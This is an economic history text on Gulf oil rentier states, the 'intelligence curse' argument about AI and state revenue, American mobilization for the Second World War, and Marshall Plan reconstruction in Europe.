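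Public jobs spread the money more widely. Governments hired citizens at good wages whether or not they needed the work done, and more than three-quarters of employed Kuwaitis still work for the state. Citizens also received free schooling and health care, subsidised housing and very cheap energy. Kuwait set the household price of electricity at 2 fils (less than one American cent) per kilowatt-hour in 1966 and still charged citizens that price sixty years later, although electricity costs many times more to produce. Cheap energy is a wasteful way to share wealth, because families with the largest villas and the most air conditioners receive the largest subsidies.

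Governments saved part of the money in sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. Kuwait set up the first in London in 1953. From 1976 it put a tenth of each year's state revenue into a separate Future Generations Fund. When Iraq invaded in August 1990 and cut off Kuwait's oil income, the government used these investments to support itself in exile and later to help rebuild the country.

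In *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy*, a study written in 2024 for Harvard's Belfer Center, Daoud (2026) counts four Gulf funds among the world's ten largest. He argues that these funds don't show the Gulf moving beyond oil-style income, because dividends from foreign shares, like oil revenue, come from abroad and go to the government, and earning them employs few citizens.

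### Who did the work

The Gulf states had too few citizens, and at first too few educated ones, to build and run their new cities. Governments brought in Egyptian and Palestinian teachers, Yemeni builders and, increasingly from the 1970s, workers from South and South-East Asia. Foreigners now make up more than nine in ten workers in Qatar and the UAE, about four in five in Kuwait and most in Saudi Arabia.

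Under the sponsorship system (*kafala*), a migrant's right to live in the country depends on an employer. For decades a worker in most Gulf states could not change jobs without the employer's consent, and many employers illegally kept workers' passports. Hardly any migrants could become citizens, however long they stayed. Qatar ended the consent rule in 2020 and set a minimum wage, and other states have loosened their rules, though enforcement is patchy.

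*The Gulf's Renewed Oil Wealth* (Maloney, 2008) describes two stories on one page of a Qatari newspaper. Employers in Bahrain were offering foreign labourers an extra $40 a month to end a series of strikes, and someone in the UAE had paid $14 million for a car number plate at a charity auction.

A Gulf state could send its migrants away for good, whereas the Chinese migrants who lost their jobs in 2009 could go home to a plot of land and return later. After Yemen's government refused to back the coalition against Iraq in 1990, Saudi Arabia withdrew Yemenis' special residence rights, and about 800,000 of them left within months.

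Some people who considered themselves Kuwaiti also missed out on the oil money. Governments have a reason to limit citizenship when it brings a share of that money. About 100,000 *bidun*, or stateless people, live in Kuwait, many from families that failed to register when the state listed its citizens around 1960. Since 2024 the government has also withdrawn citizenship from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it through marriage.

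### Rulers who do not need taxes

A rentier state depends largely on rent from abroad. The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its modern meaning in 1970, applying it to governments that receive substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. In 1987 the Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi added that the rent must go directly to the state and that only a few people can be involved in producing it. Remittances do not count, because they go to families. The Italian scholar Giacomo Luciani distinguished "production states", which tax their economies, from "allocation states", which get more than 40 percent of their revenue from oil or other foreign sources and mostly spend it.

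Luciani's distinction leads to the claim that a ruler with oil doesn't need to tax people and so can ignore them. A king who needs taxes has to persuade people to pay, and they can demand a say in return, as English parliaments did.

In 1938 Kuwait's merchants, whose customs duties helped fund the ruler, forced him to accept an elected council, which he dissolved within months. Once oil money arrived, the ruling family no longer needed the merchants' duties, and it won their acquiescence through land purchases and business privileges. But Kuwait adopted a constitution in 1962 and elected the Gulf's most assertive parliament, although it levied almost no taxes. Emirs suspended parliament in 1976, 1986 and 2024.

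The link between tax and representation is also open to doubt. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but hardly ever to demands for democracy.

### Does oil keep dictators in power?

The Gulf alone is not enough to establish whether oil wealth hinders democracy, because nearly all its governments have been authoritarian since independence and there is no democratic Gulf oil state to compare them with. Michael Ross therefore studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries with larger fuel exports relative to GDP were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population and how democratic the country had been five years earlier. The pattern held outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm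 exports did not.

Ross considered three explanations. Governments might use oil money to keep taxes low and hand out favours, or to pay for police and soldiers. Countries might also grow rich from oil without the schooling and factory work that helped people organise elsewhere.

In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the finding that oil makes countries less democratic. Measuring oil reliance as oil exports divided by GDP can mislead, because a badly run country has a small GDP. If two countries each export $1,000 of oil per person, but GDP per person is $2,000 in one and $40,000 in the other, their oil reliance is 50 percent and 2.5 percent. When a dictator ruins the rest of the economy, oil reliance rises, and oil can then appear to have caused the dictatorship. Haber and Menaldo instead used oil income per person and followed each country over time, with data going back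 to 1800 for some measures. They found that countries did not become less democratic as their oil income rose.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reran the same models on the same data but let the effect of oil change around 1980. It also found no strong evidence of an oil curse before then. Afterwards, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate when the threshold for counting as a producer was raised from $100 of oil per person to $500.

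Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the nationalisations of the 1970s. Until then a handful of Western companies kept most of the profit, so rulers had little rent to spend. Most of the earlier years in Haber and Menaldo's data could not have shown a curse anyway, since only four countries produced significant amounts of oil in 1949. Andersen and Ross also object to judging oil states by their own past, because many became somewhat more democratic but countries without oil democratised much faster.

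This reply is convincing about the long time span but does not end the dispute. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent's *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* tries several measures of democracy and finds no robust long-run effect of oil rents per person. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* summarises work by Thad Dunning showing that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it. The Gulf fits the proposed timing only loosely, since Kuwait was already sharing out large oil revenues in the 1950s.

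*The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) argues that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. The evidence supports this narrower claim better than the idea that oil turns democracies into dictatorships.

### The crash of 1982 and the price of oil

Saudi Arabia's oil revenue rose from under $3 billion in 1972 to about $100 billion in 1981. Some of the Gulf's new money went into speculation. When Kuwait's official stock market fell in 1977, the government bought shares to support prices, which led investors to expect a rescue. They moved to an unofficial market, the Souk al-Manakh, which traded shares in lightly regulated companies registered elsewhere in the Gulf. Buyers paid with post-dated cheques, promising far more than the current price because they expected to sell at a profit before the cheque fell due.

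In August 1982 sellers began cashing cheques early, and the buyers could not pay. The outstanding cheques came to about $94 billion, more than four times Kuwait's GDP. The government compensated small investors and spent years supporting the banks.

Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and Saudi revenue fell to around a fifth of its peak. Hiring people in a boom is easier than dismissing them afterwards, so governments cut construction, drew on savings and borrowed instead. Maloney reports that Middle Eastern oil producers had spent about 75 percent of their extra revenue in earlier booms, but only a third between 2002 and 2005. Saudi Arabia used the later boom to cut its debt from 97 to 41 percent of GDP. But the Gulf's costs kept rising. Daoud cites IMF estimates that the oil price at which the Gulf can cover its imports and the money migrants send home rose from $47 a barrel in 2016 to $64 in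 2024.

Governments have had less success in moving citizens into private jobs. A Kuwaiti graduate who can earn more for shorter hours in a ministry has little reason to join a private company, and the company can hire a foreigner for less. In 2011 Saudi Arabia made firms employ a minimum share of Saudis. The economist Jennifer Peck (2017) estimated that the quotas created 63,000 jobs for Saudis in 16 months, but that about 11,000 firms closed. More Saudis, especially women, have since taken private jobs.

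### Taxes, savings and the war of 2026

Taxes still bring in less than 5 percent of GDP in the Gulf, according to Daoud, compared with about 25 percent in rich countries. The IMF's *Enhancing Resilience to Global Shocks* (2025) notes that Kuwait and Qatar had not yet introduced the value-added tax that the Gulf states had agreed on. Oman has promised an income tax on high earners from January 2028, which would be the region's first.

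The IMF also calculated how much each government could spend without leaving later generations poorer. The idea is to treat oil in the ground and money in the funds as one stock of wealth, and to spend only what keeps that wealth constant per person:

sustainable yearly spending from wealth = wealth × (return after inflation − population growth)

A government with $1 trillion of wealth, a 3 percent return and 1 percent population growth could spend $20 billion a year without reducing wealth per person. The IMF estimated that Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Saudi Arabia needed to cut spending or raise revenue by between 6 and 18 percent of their non-oil GDP, while the UAE and Qatar were roughly on target or better.

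Those figures predate the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, which closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which the Gulf ships most of its oil and gas. *IMF sees Gulf economies shrink in 2026 as Hormuz closure bites* (IANS, 2026) reports the IMF's October forecasts that GDP will fall this year by 16.7 percent in Kuwait and 15.6 percent in Qatar, with most of the loss recovered in 2027. Saudi Arabia, which can also export through the Red Sea, is forecast to shrink by 3.3 percent. Oman is forecast to grow by 4.1 percent (Gulam, 2026, *Oman economy to grow 4.1% as Gulf faces contraction*). *Gulf faces economic contraction nearly as acute as COVID shock* (Sergie, 2026) points to Oman's earlier reforms, but Oman's oil terminal also lies outside the strait.

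Saudi Arabia's 2027 budget plans a deficit of 191 billion riyals (about $51 billion). Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026) reports that the non-oil economy reached a record 57.7 percent of GDP. This is partly because war cut oil output, which raised the non-oil share. MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026) describes government cuts to utility subsidies that offset a 31 percent rise in the cost of its debt.

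Kuwait's finance ministry reported a deficit of 7.1 billion dinars (about $23 billion) for the year to March 2026, up from about 1 billion the year before. The war covered only the last month of that year, so it cannot be the main cause. The IMF's prewar forecasts showed a large surplus because the IMF counts income from Kuwait's wealth fund and the ministry does not. The government has still been borrowing while it protects the fund. *Kuwait borrowed $25 billion in the last 5 years!* (Arab Times, 2026) forecasts more borrowing.

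Daoud uses the theory to predict that reform plans will probably fail if they leave politics unchanged, because rents pay for a bargain that both rulers and citizens want to keep. But he expects these governments to survive the decline of oil by finding new rents, as Bahrain did when it reclaimed land from the sea and sold it to developers.

### The intelligence curse

In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argued that advanced AI could turn every state into a rentier state. They say governments build schools and roads largely because educated, healthy people produce more and pay more tax. If AI did most work better and more cheaply than people, revenue would come from a few AI companies and the firms that use their systems. Educating a child would no longer bring the state a return, so the state would stop doing it. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse.

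They expect AI to be a worse curse than oil, because oil runs out and oil states still need some workers and soldiers, whereas AI could improve indefinitely and staff the army and the bureaucracy. They suggest watching how governments raise money as a warning sign. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplied about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

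Gulf rulers paid for schools and hospitals even though they did not need their citizens' taxes or, for the most part, their labour. This contradicts the simplest version of the argument that rulers provide for citizens only when they depend on them. Education, health, social development and municipal services take up 39 percent of the 2027 Saudi budget.

Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers of oil states shared the money when they feared revolt. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar oil rents per person. Oman's sultan took power in 1970, during a rebellion in the south, and quickly expanded public services. Child deaths there fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where a small circle around the president kept the money, they fell from 263 to 109.

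This answer is only partly reassuring. Drago and Laine accept that threats of revolt have made rulers generous, but argue that a government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would have less reason to fear revolt. If they are right, the Gulf's experience supports their worry.

Migrants fit the theory less well than citizens do. They did most of the productive work in the Gulf but received the smallest share of the oil rent, while citizens received the most whether or not they produced anything. Being useful to the economy was neither necessary nor sufficient for a claim on the state. Such a claim depended on legal membership and some ability to make trouble for the ruler. People who lost their jobs to AI would still be citizens and, in democracies, voters.

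Norway is an example of a democracy saving its oil wealth. It had been a stable democracy with a capable civil service for decades when companies found oil there in 1969. Parliament put the state's oil income into a fund that invests only abroad, and governments aim to spend no more than the fund's expected return, now set at 3 percent a year. The fund is worth around $2 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. But oil supplies only about 30 percent of state revenue and most of the rest comes from ordinary taxes, so Norway has always depended on its workers. Its experience therefore doesn't show what a democracy does when it no longer needs people's labour.

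The Gulf states' generosity also depended on their small populations. In the 1990s, fuel exports were worth about 45 percent of GDP in both Kuwait and Nigeria, and the two countries pumped similar amounts of oil, but Nigeria had more than fifty times as many people. AI revenue would have to be enormous to support a large country as oil supported Kuwait. Drago and Laine expect it to be. Governments could then afford to be generous, but it is uncertain whether anyone could make them share the money.

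Kuwait sold its oil to foreign customers, so its oil income didn't depend on Kuwaitis having jobs. Most AI companies in a large economy would sell mainly to domestic firms and households, which need income to buy anything. Drago and Laine reply that companies and governments could trade with one another and leave ordinary consumers out. Even then, a government that depended on taxes from a few domestic companies would have to bargain with their owners, much as Kuwait's ruler had to bargain with his merchants before oil. A country with no AI companies of its own would have little such revenue to distribute.

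## How the United States converted its economy for the Second World War

The American government paid for the Second World War out of what Americans produced, unlike the Gulf governments, which could build new cities with money from abroad and ask little of their citizens. It taxed Americans, borrowed from them and stopped factories from making many of the goods they wanted to buy. Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2023) reports that total government purchases rose from 9 percent of GDP when the war began to 44 percent in 1945, then fell to 16 percent by 1948.

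Most of the change came after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, calculates that barely 5 percent of the war's military spending had occurred by then, and that factories had finished only one in twelve of the aircraft they would eventually build. The table gives rounded official figures.

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
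|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military spending, % of GDP (year to June) | 2 | 6 | 18 | 37 | 37 |
| Military aircraft built | 6,000 | 19,000 | 48,000 | 86,000 | 96,000 |
| Merchant ships built, million tons of carrying capacity | 0.6 | 1.1 | 8 | 19 | 16 |

The armed forces grew from 330,000 people in 1939 to more than 12 million in 1945. Factories could still expand because the Depression had left so many people out of work. Unemployment fell from about 15 percent in 1940, or nearer 10 percent if people on government relief projects count as employed, to below 2 percent by 1944. The number of women in the labour force rose from about 14 million to 19 million, but the economic historian Claudia Goldin found that most of the married women who took jobs during the war had left them by 1950.

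### Priority ratings that stopped working

Manufacturers were slow to take military orders in 1940. Car sales were recovering, and a company that built a tank factory might be left with a useless building if the war never came. To reduce the risk, Congress let firms write off the cost of a munitions plant against tax over five years. The military historian Alan Gropman notes that the measure passed the Senate Finance Committee by 11 votes to 10.

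The government directed production mainly through priority ratings. Officials graded each military contract, and factories had to fill higher-graded orders first. But officials who gave a contract a low grade would be blamed if the goods came late, and contractors could pass their own high grades on to suppliers. Soon almost every order had the top grade, A-1, so the government created ten new grades within A-1 and then a set of AA grades above them. A high grade let a firm look for steel but did not increase the supply.

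President Roosevelt also refused to put one person in charge. The commission he set up in May 1940 had seven members, no chairman and no power to decide anything. Its successor had two heads, a car executive and a union leader, and could only advise Roosevelt on priorities. Gropman adds that the military's estimates were nearly useless. The army and navy's joint board estimated that the first two years of war would require 25,000 tons of copper, but the true figure was close to a million.

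In January 1942 Roosevelt created the War Production Board under Donald Nelson, an executive from the retailer Sears. Nelson soon agreed that the army and navy could place orders without the board's approval, giving up much of his control over production. The board ended civilian car production in February 1942.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

The board's first replacement for the ratings asked manufacturers to report their contracts and stocks so that Washington could decide how much of a long list of materials each could buy. It had nowhere near enough staff for this. Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker, then designed the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed only steel, copper and aluminium. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, describe how it worked:

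1. The army, the navy and other agencies estimated how much of each metal they needed.
2. The board compared the estimates with expected supply and cut them.
3. Each agency divided its allotment among its main contractors.
4. Contractors passed numbered allotments to their suppliers, and the numbers worked as ration tickets at the mill.

In the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 27.5 percent more carbon steel than the board expected mills to make. The board allotted them about 86 percent of their requests and left them to choose which projects to drop.

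Landon-Lane and Rockoff found in monthly figures that munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the Controlled Materials Plan became compulsory in July 1943. Historians have often called the plan the turning point of the production effort because output nearly doubled between 1942 and 1943, but growth had accelerated in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and it slowed around the end of 1943. Agencies and contractors also left some of their metal allotments unused, which suggests that metal was no longer scarce.

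They argue that munitions were slow to arrive in 1942 mainly because factories take time to build. They compare the mobilization to the California gold rush of 1849, with firms hurrying in because the contracts paid well. Rockoff had praised the plan in an earlier book, so he was correcting himself. The monthly figures are good evidence that the plan came too late to explain the success, but they don't show that the economy could have managed without controls. Bans on making cars and other civilian goods had begun to free metal and workers before the plan started.

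### Contracts, factories and prices

Most aircraft contracts paid a company's audited costs plus a fixed fee for each aircraft, so a firm could accept an order for a bomber it had never built without knowing what the bomber would cost. But companies had little reason to save money. Congress limited profit margins, to 4 percent by the end of the war, and officials renegotiated many contracts afterwards.

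The government also paid for most of the new factories and owned many of them. Field estimates that government plants added 8 percent to the capital that manufacturers were using in 1941 and 50 percent in 1944. Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, shows that money alone could not produce aircraft quickly. Construction began in the spring of 1941, the plant delivered very few aircraft in 1942, and by 1944 it was finishing about one bomber an hour.

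War workers earned good wages while shops had less to sell, which would normally drive up prices. In the spring of 1942 the Office of Price Administration froze most prices at their March level. More than 5,000 local boards, staffed largely by volunteers, issued ration books for goods such as sugar, meat, petrol and shoes, so a shopper needed stamps as well as money. Consumer prices rose by about 11 percent in 1942 and less than 2 percent in 1944. The official index did not capture black-market sales or some of the decline in the quality of goods, so true inflation was higher. Taxes took away some of the extra spending power. The number of Americans who owed income tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million by 1945.

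### The learning curve

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright published a rule for estimating the cost of aircraft. Each time a factory doubles the total number it has ever built, the cost of one more falls by a fixed share. If r is that share, then:

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^b, where b = log₂(1 − r)

Suppose the first ship from a yard costs $1 million and the cost per ship falls by 20 percent each time the number built doubles. The second ship costs $800,000, the fourth $640,000 and the eighth $512,000. The savings slow down because each doubling takes more ships than the last, so the next 20 percent drop comes only with the sixteenth ship.

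The standard example is the Liberty ship, a plain cargo vessel that American yards built to one design. At Calship, a yard in Los Angeles, the first Liberty ship took 273 days and 1.7 million hours of labour, and the last, about 336 ships later, took 48 days and 475,000 hours (Thompson 1997, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*). That works out to a fall of about 14 percent in labour per ship each time the number of ships built doubled, within the range of 12 to 24 percent that an earlier study had found across the yards.

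Economists usually took this as evidence of learning by doing. Thompson found in the archives that the yard itself had changed. Calship laid its first keel while the yard was still being built, so early crews did by hand what later crews did with cranes and welding machines. The government eventually approved about three times the original construction budget for the yard. Investment and the number of ships built rose so closely together that anyone using a formula with only the number of ships would mistake the effect of new equipment for the effect of practice.

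Managers may have learned which cranes to buy only by building ships, but Thompson argues that the big investments followed new government orders, such as those placed after Pearl Harbor and after heavy losses to German submarines in 1942.

The ships also got worse as they got faster to build. In January 1943 the tanker *Schenectady*, one day old, split almost in two in calm water at its dock in Oregon. Some welders, whose bonuses depended on speed, had stuffed joints with loose metal and welded over it. Of Calship's 306 standard Liberty ships, 63 developed fractures, 19 of them severe. Thompson estimates that, for ships begun before design changes in the spring of 1943, the fall in labour hours raised the chance of a fracture from about zero to almost a third. The design changes cut the higher figure to about a tenth.

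Thompson's 1997 draft attributes most of the rise in output per worker to investment, a small part to lower quality, and almost none to learning. He softened this conclusion in the version published in 2001, which still attributes some of the rise to learning. The exact split is uncertain because his detailed accounting covers one yard and uses guesses about how quickly new equipment came into use. But the 14 percent clearly includes the effects of more than practice.

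### Did the war make factories more productive?

Aircraft plants pose a similar problem, because the government gave more orders to factories that were already good at building aircraft. To get around this, Ilzetzki predicted each plant's orders from the output of all the other plants making the same broad type of aircraft. Commanders wanted more bombers or fighters as strategy changed with events in battle, regardless of how well a particular factory built them.

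When demand for a plant's aircraft rose by 1 percent, its total factor productivity rose by about a third of a percent within a year. The gain was 60 to 100 percent larger in plants that had started the war running their machines or workers hardest. These plants could not simply add another shift, so they had more reason to change how they worked. They were more likely to replace near-handmade production with assembly lines, sent more work to subcontractors, and were better at keeping workers from missing shifts.

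Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, reaches a much gloomier result for manufacturing as a whole. Total factor productivity grew by about 3 percent a year between 1929 and 1941, then fell by 1.4 percent a year between 1941 and 1948. He compares 1941 with 1948 because both were essentially peacetime years, when prices were meaningful. Productivity fell faster during the war, by 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945, but those figures are less reliable because the Commerce Department had no good way to price weapons and assumed that munitions prices were flat.

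Field's explanation is that factories kept having to make unfamiliar products. A plant might cut the cost of B-24 bombers month after month, then switch to the B-29, which cost about three times as much, and begin learning again. A factory can therefore become less efficient overall even as the cost of each model falls. Most of what workers had learned was of little use after 1945, when the country stopped making most of these weapons. In his 2022 book, Field also blames shortages of natural rubber and, on the East Coast, oil.

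Both findings can be right. Ilzetzki measures how one production line improved at building one model, while Field measures all of manufacturing through two complete changes in what it produced. Field's figure of 1.4 percent depends heavily on how he values war plants that had little peacetime use, because counting them as capital lowers measured productivity. But output per hour of labour, which doesn't depend on that valuation, hardly grew between 1941 and 1948 either. The economist Robert Gordon still disagrees with Field. There is strong evidence that pressure improved particular plants, but only weak evidence that the war gave American industry a lasting lead in efficiency.

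### Research and new factory towns

Wartime research had a more lasting effect than practice on the assembly line, because knowledge of subjects such as radar electronics had many uses in peacetime, unlike skill at riveting a B-24. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, under the engineer Vannevar Bush, signed more than 2,000 contracts with universities and companies for work on radar, penicillin and other technologies. In *America, Jump-started*, Gross and Sampat (2020) traced the inventions it funded and found that the money set off clusters of technology firms around the country, with more start-ups and more high-tech jobs, and that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. They also found that American invention as a whole shifted permanently towards the fields the office had funded.

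In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat argue that much of the approach used by the Office of Scientific Research and Development suits other crises, but they warn against generalising too far from the war and do not recommend copying the office for every problem.

Some of the new factories also changed the places around them. For security, the government put many plants outside the big industrial cities, in places that might not otherwise have attracted one. In *The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development*, Garin and Rothbaum (2024) compared these counties with similar ones that got no plant. Men born there before the war earned about $1,200 (2.5 percent) more a year as adults, in 2020 dollars, and those from poorer families gained most. This was probably because they could get well-paid factory jobs nearby as adults, since a better childhood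 environment seems to have mattered less. Garin and Rothbaum doubt that a modern programme could easily repeat this, because factory jobs no longer pay so well relative to other work.

### Why people accepted the controls

Japan's attack gave Americans a common enemy, and almost everybody expected the controls to end with the war. Congress wrote an expiry date into the price control law and had to keep renewing it. Full employment also made the controls easier to accept. A welder who had been out of work in 1938 might have to do without beef or a new car, but he had a steady wage with overtime. The economists Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez estimate that the richest tenth's share of income fell from about 45 percent in 1940 to about a third in 1944.

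Rationing by stamps spread the shortages more evenly than high prices would have, and people's neighbours ran the ration boards. Compliance was far from perfect. Forged petrol coupons were common, and about half a million coal miners went on strike over pay in 1943. Political support for price control collapsed quickly once Japan had surrendered, which is the best evidence that the war itself held the system together.

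### Internment and segregated work

In February 1942 Roosevelt signed an order that let the army remove people from the West Coast. The army sent about 120,000 people of Japanese descent to guarded camps, and around two-thirds of them were American citizens. Families had days or weeks to sell homes, farms and shops, often for very little. In Hawaii, much closer to Japan, people of Japanese descent made up over a third of the population and did much of the essential work, and the government interned only a small number of them. In 1988 Congress apologised and paid each survivor $20,000.

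Black workers had to fight for a place in the war factories. In 1941 the union leader A. Philip Randolph threatened to lead a mass march on Washington, and Roosevelt responded by banning discrimination in defence work and creating a committee to hear complaints. The committee had little power to punish anyone, but Black workers' share of war jobs rose from about 3 percent in early 1942 to 8 percent in 1945 as employers ran out of white men to hire. In 1943 white shipyard workers in Mobile, Alabama, rioted after the company promoted twelve Black welders. The armed forces remained segregated throughout the war.

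### Lifting the controls

The government cancelled most munitions contracts within weeks of Japan's surrender in August 1945. It settled them quickly under a 1944 law, so that firms had cash to convert back to civilian goods. It sold many war plants cheaply, including a Utah steelworks that had cost it around $200 million and that U.S. Steel bought for $47.5 million. Petrol rationing ended the day after the surrender and most other rationing by the end of the year, though sugar stayed rationed until 1947.

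Price controls ended less smoothly. President Truman vetoed a weak extension of the price control law in June 1946, and controls lapsed for almost a month. When Congress restored some of them, ranchers held cattle back from market and shops ran out of meat. Truman ended meat controls in October and nearly all the others in November, keeping mainly those on rents. Consumer prices rose by 18 percent during 1946, which reduced what families could buy with their savings in war bonds. More than 4 million workers went on strike that year, many to make up for wages that wartime controls had held down.

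Many economists had expected the Depression to return when military orders stopped. Unemployment stayed at about 4 percent in 1946, even as the armed forces sent home some 10 million people. Households had saved during the war and now wanted cars, refrigerators and houses. The GI Bill, a 1944 law, paid for millions of veterans to study or train before looking for work.

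## How Western Europe and Japan rebuilt after 1945

The United States ended the war with far more factories than it had in 1940, while millions of people in Europe and Japan were living in ruins. In early 1946 German industry produced about a fifth of its prewar output. An American report in 1947 forecast that just repairing the damaged homes in the areas under American control would take around thirty years. But West German and Italian income per head roughly tripled between 1950 and 1973, and Japan's rose six-fold.

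### Reconstruction growth

Reconstruction growth is the fast growth an economy can achieve while it replaces what a war has destroyed or put out of use. Bombs destroy buildings and machines more easily than skills, designs and firms. A toolmaker whose workshop has burned down still knows his trade, so a new lathe restores much of his lost output, while the same lathe would add little to a workshop that already had ten.

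A formula that economists often use shows the size of the effect:

output = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Suppose a war destroys half of a country's capital and leaves its labour and productivity unchanged. If output varies with the cube root of capital, it falls to 0.5^(1/3), or 79 percent of its old level. Capital is now scarce, so one more unit of it adds 1.6 times as much output as before (0.79 / 0.5). An investment that used to return 10 percent a year now returns 16 percent. If firms respond by rebuilding the lost half over ten years, output rises by 26 percent, which adds about 2.3 percentage points a year to growth.

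Rebuilding destroyed capital speeds up growth only until the capital is restored, so it cannot by itself explain a tripling of income. The rest of the growth came from investment that raised capital above its prewar level, workers leaving farms, and American technology.

West Germany also fits the theory less well than photographs of its cities suggest. As Vonyó explains in *The Audit of Defeat* (2018), bombing and ground fighting destroyed only 17.4 percent of its industrial capital and seriously damaged only 6.5 percent of its machinery. The Nazi government had invested so heavily in war industry that the country had more industrial capital in 1948 than before the war. The factories the Allies dismantled as reparations made up about 4 percent of the total.

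The worst damage was to railways and housing. In the last months of the war, coal output in the Ruhr halved, yet the piles of coal at the mines grew fivefold because trains and barges could not move it. By 1950 West Germany had also taken in 7.9 million ethnic Germans expelled from Eastern Europe and 1.6 million refugees from the Soviet zone. Historians' estimates of deaths in the expulsions run from about half a million to more than 2 million.

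The cities had no housing for the newcomers, so many lived in villages far from any factory. At the end of 1950, unemployment was about 22 percent in rural Schleswig-Holstein and below 5 percent in industrial North Rhine-Westphalia. Two years earlier, 44 percent of industrial machinery was idle.

In the formula, putting the idle 44 percent of machines back to work would raise output by about a fifth without any new ones. West Germany could therefore grow quickly by repairing bridges and building flats near its existing factories. According to Bocconi University's summary of Vonyó's research, urban housing and the resettlement of refugees were the state's biggest contribution to the economic miracle.

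Machines were idle partly because of housing, but also because firms had little reason until 1948 to sell at controlled prices for money that was nearly worthless. In June that year the Western occupiers of Germany replaced the currency, the German economics director Ludwig Erhard lifted many price controls, and goods appeared in shop windows within days.

### What the Marshall Plan paid for and required

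In June 1947 the American secretary of state, George Marshall, announced a programme of aid for Europe. Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave 17 countries about $13 billion, or $130 billion in 2010 prices, according to *Reconstruction Aid, Public Infrastructure, and Economic Development* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2023). The total was about 5 percent of American GDP in 1948. Italy, the third largest recipient, got an average of 2.3 percent of its GDP a year, a fairly typical share.

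American aid paid for imports and also gave European governments local currency to spend. When a French mill ordered American cotton, Washington paid the exporter in dollars. The mill paid in francs, which went into a "counterpart fund" that the French government could spend only with American approval. France used much of this money for its national investment plan, which favoured coal, steel, electricity and railways. By approving this spending, American officials supported planning even though they wanted freer markets.

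In return, each government promised to stabilise its currency, work towards a balanced budget and lower its trade barriers. The recipients also had to agree on how to divide the aid, and they set up the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation to do this. Its members agreed to remove import quotas in stages, from three-quarters of their private trade with one another by early 1951.

### Did the money or the conditions matter more?

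The economists Bradford De Long and Barry Eichengreen argued in 1993 that Marshall Plan aid was too small to have done much through investment. A rough calculation supports them. If a country received aid worth 2.5 percent of its GDP each year for four years, invested all of it and earned a very high return of 30 percent a year, its output would end up about 3 percent higher. The recipients' output grew by roughly a quarter during the four years of aid.

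They concluded that the Marshall Plan worked mainly by changing policy. Balancing the budget and lifting price controls makes many voters poorer for a while, and aid reduced these losses. American officials could also apply pressure, as in 1948, when they held back French counterpart funds until the government moved to reduce its deficit. In a VoxEU column, Vonyó similarly argues that the plan's value lay in its political conditions, and adds that it weakened communist parties and made West German recovery acceptable to France.

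The historian Alan Milward argued in 1984 that Europe's recovery was well under way before Marshall Plan aid arrived. Some of the reforms also don't fit the argument that the aid's conditions produced them. Italy's central bank ended inflation by restricting credit in late 1947, months before Congress approved the plan. The occupying armies introduced West Germany's new currency. Britain received more aid than any other country and still rationed meat until 1954.

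Aid could also have mattered more than its size suggests by removing bottlenecks. A mill with no cotton produces nothing, so one shipload can be worth far more than its price. *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951*, an encyclopedia entry, cites research finding that American raw materials sped up West German manufacturing in this way. It also cites Eichengreen and Marc Uzan's view that such effects were probably temporary.

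Comparing countries is unlikely to settle the dispute, because there were only 17 recipients and each had its own politics, war damage and trade. The claim about policy is plausible but the hardest to test, because nobody can observe what French or Italian governments would have done without the aid.

### Roads, tractors and managers in Italy

To avoid differences in national policy, Bianchi and Giorcelli compared provinces within Italy. They collected records of all 14,912 reconstruction projects that the Marshall Plan financed there. More than half of the money went to roads and railways.

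Comparing Italian provinces that got larger grants with those that got smaller ones could mislead, since American officials may have favoured poorer places. Bianchi and Giorcelli therefore used bombing to predict the size of each province's grant. After Italy surrendered in 1943, Allied aircraft attacked roads, railways and German troops along the moving front, and a province's prewar wealth had little to do with how many bombs fell on it. Heavily bombed provinces later received larger grants. The most heavily bombed fifth of provinces spent 80 percent of the money on new infrastructure, such as a second railway track, while the least bombed fifth spent 98 percent on restoring what had been there.

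An extra $29 million in grants, a typical difference between provinces, raised wheat and corn output by about a fifth. It also cut the number of farm workers by 23 percent and added nearly 2,000 tractors, compared with a prewar average of about 450 per province. Industrial employment and the number of small industrial firms also grew. Output rose most for crops that spoil quickly, as expected if better transport caused the gains. Peach output rose eightfold, while walnut output did not clearly change.

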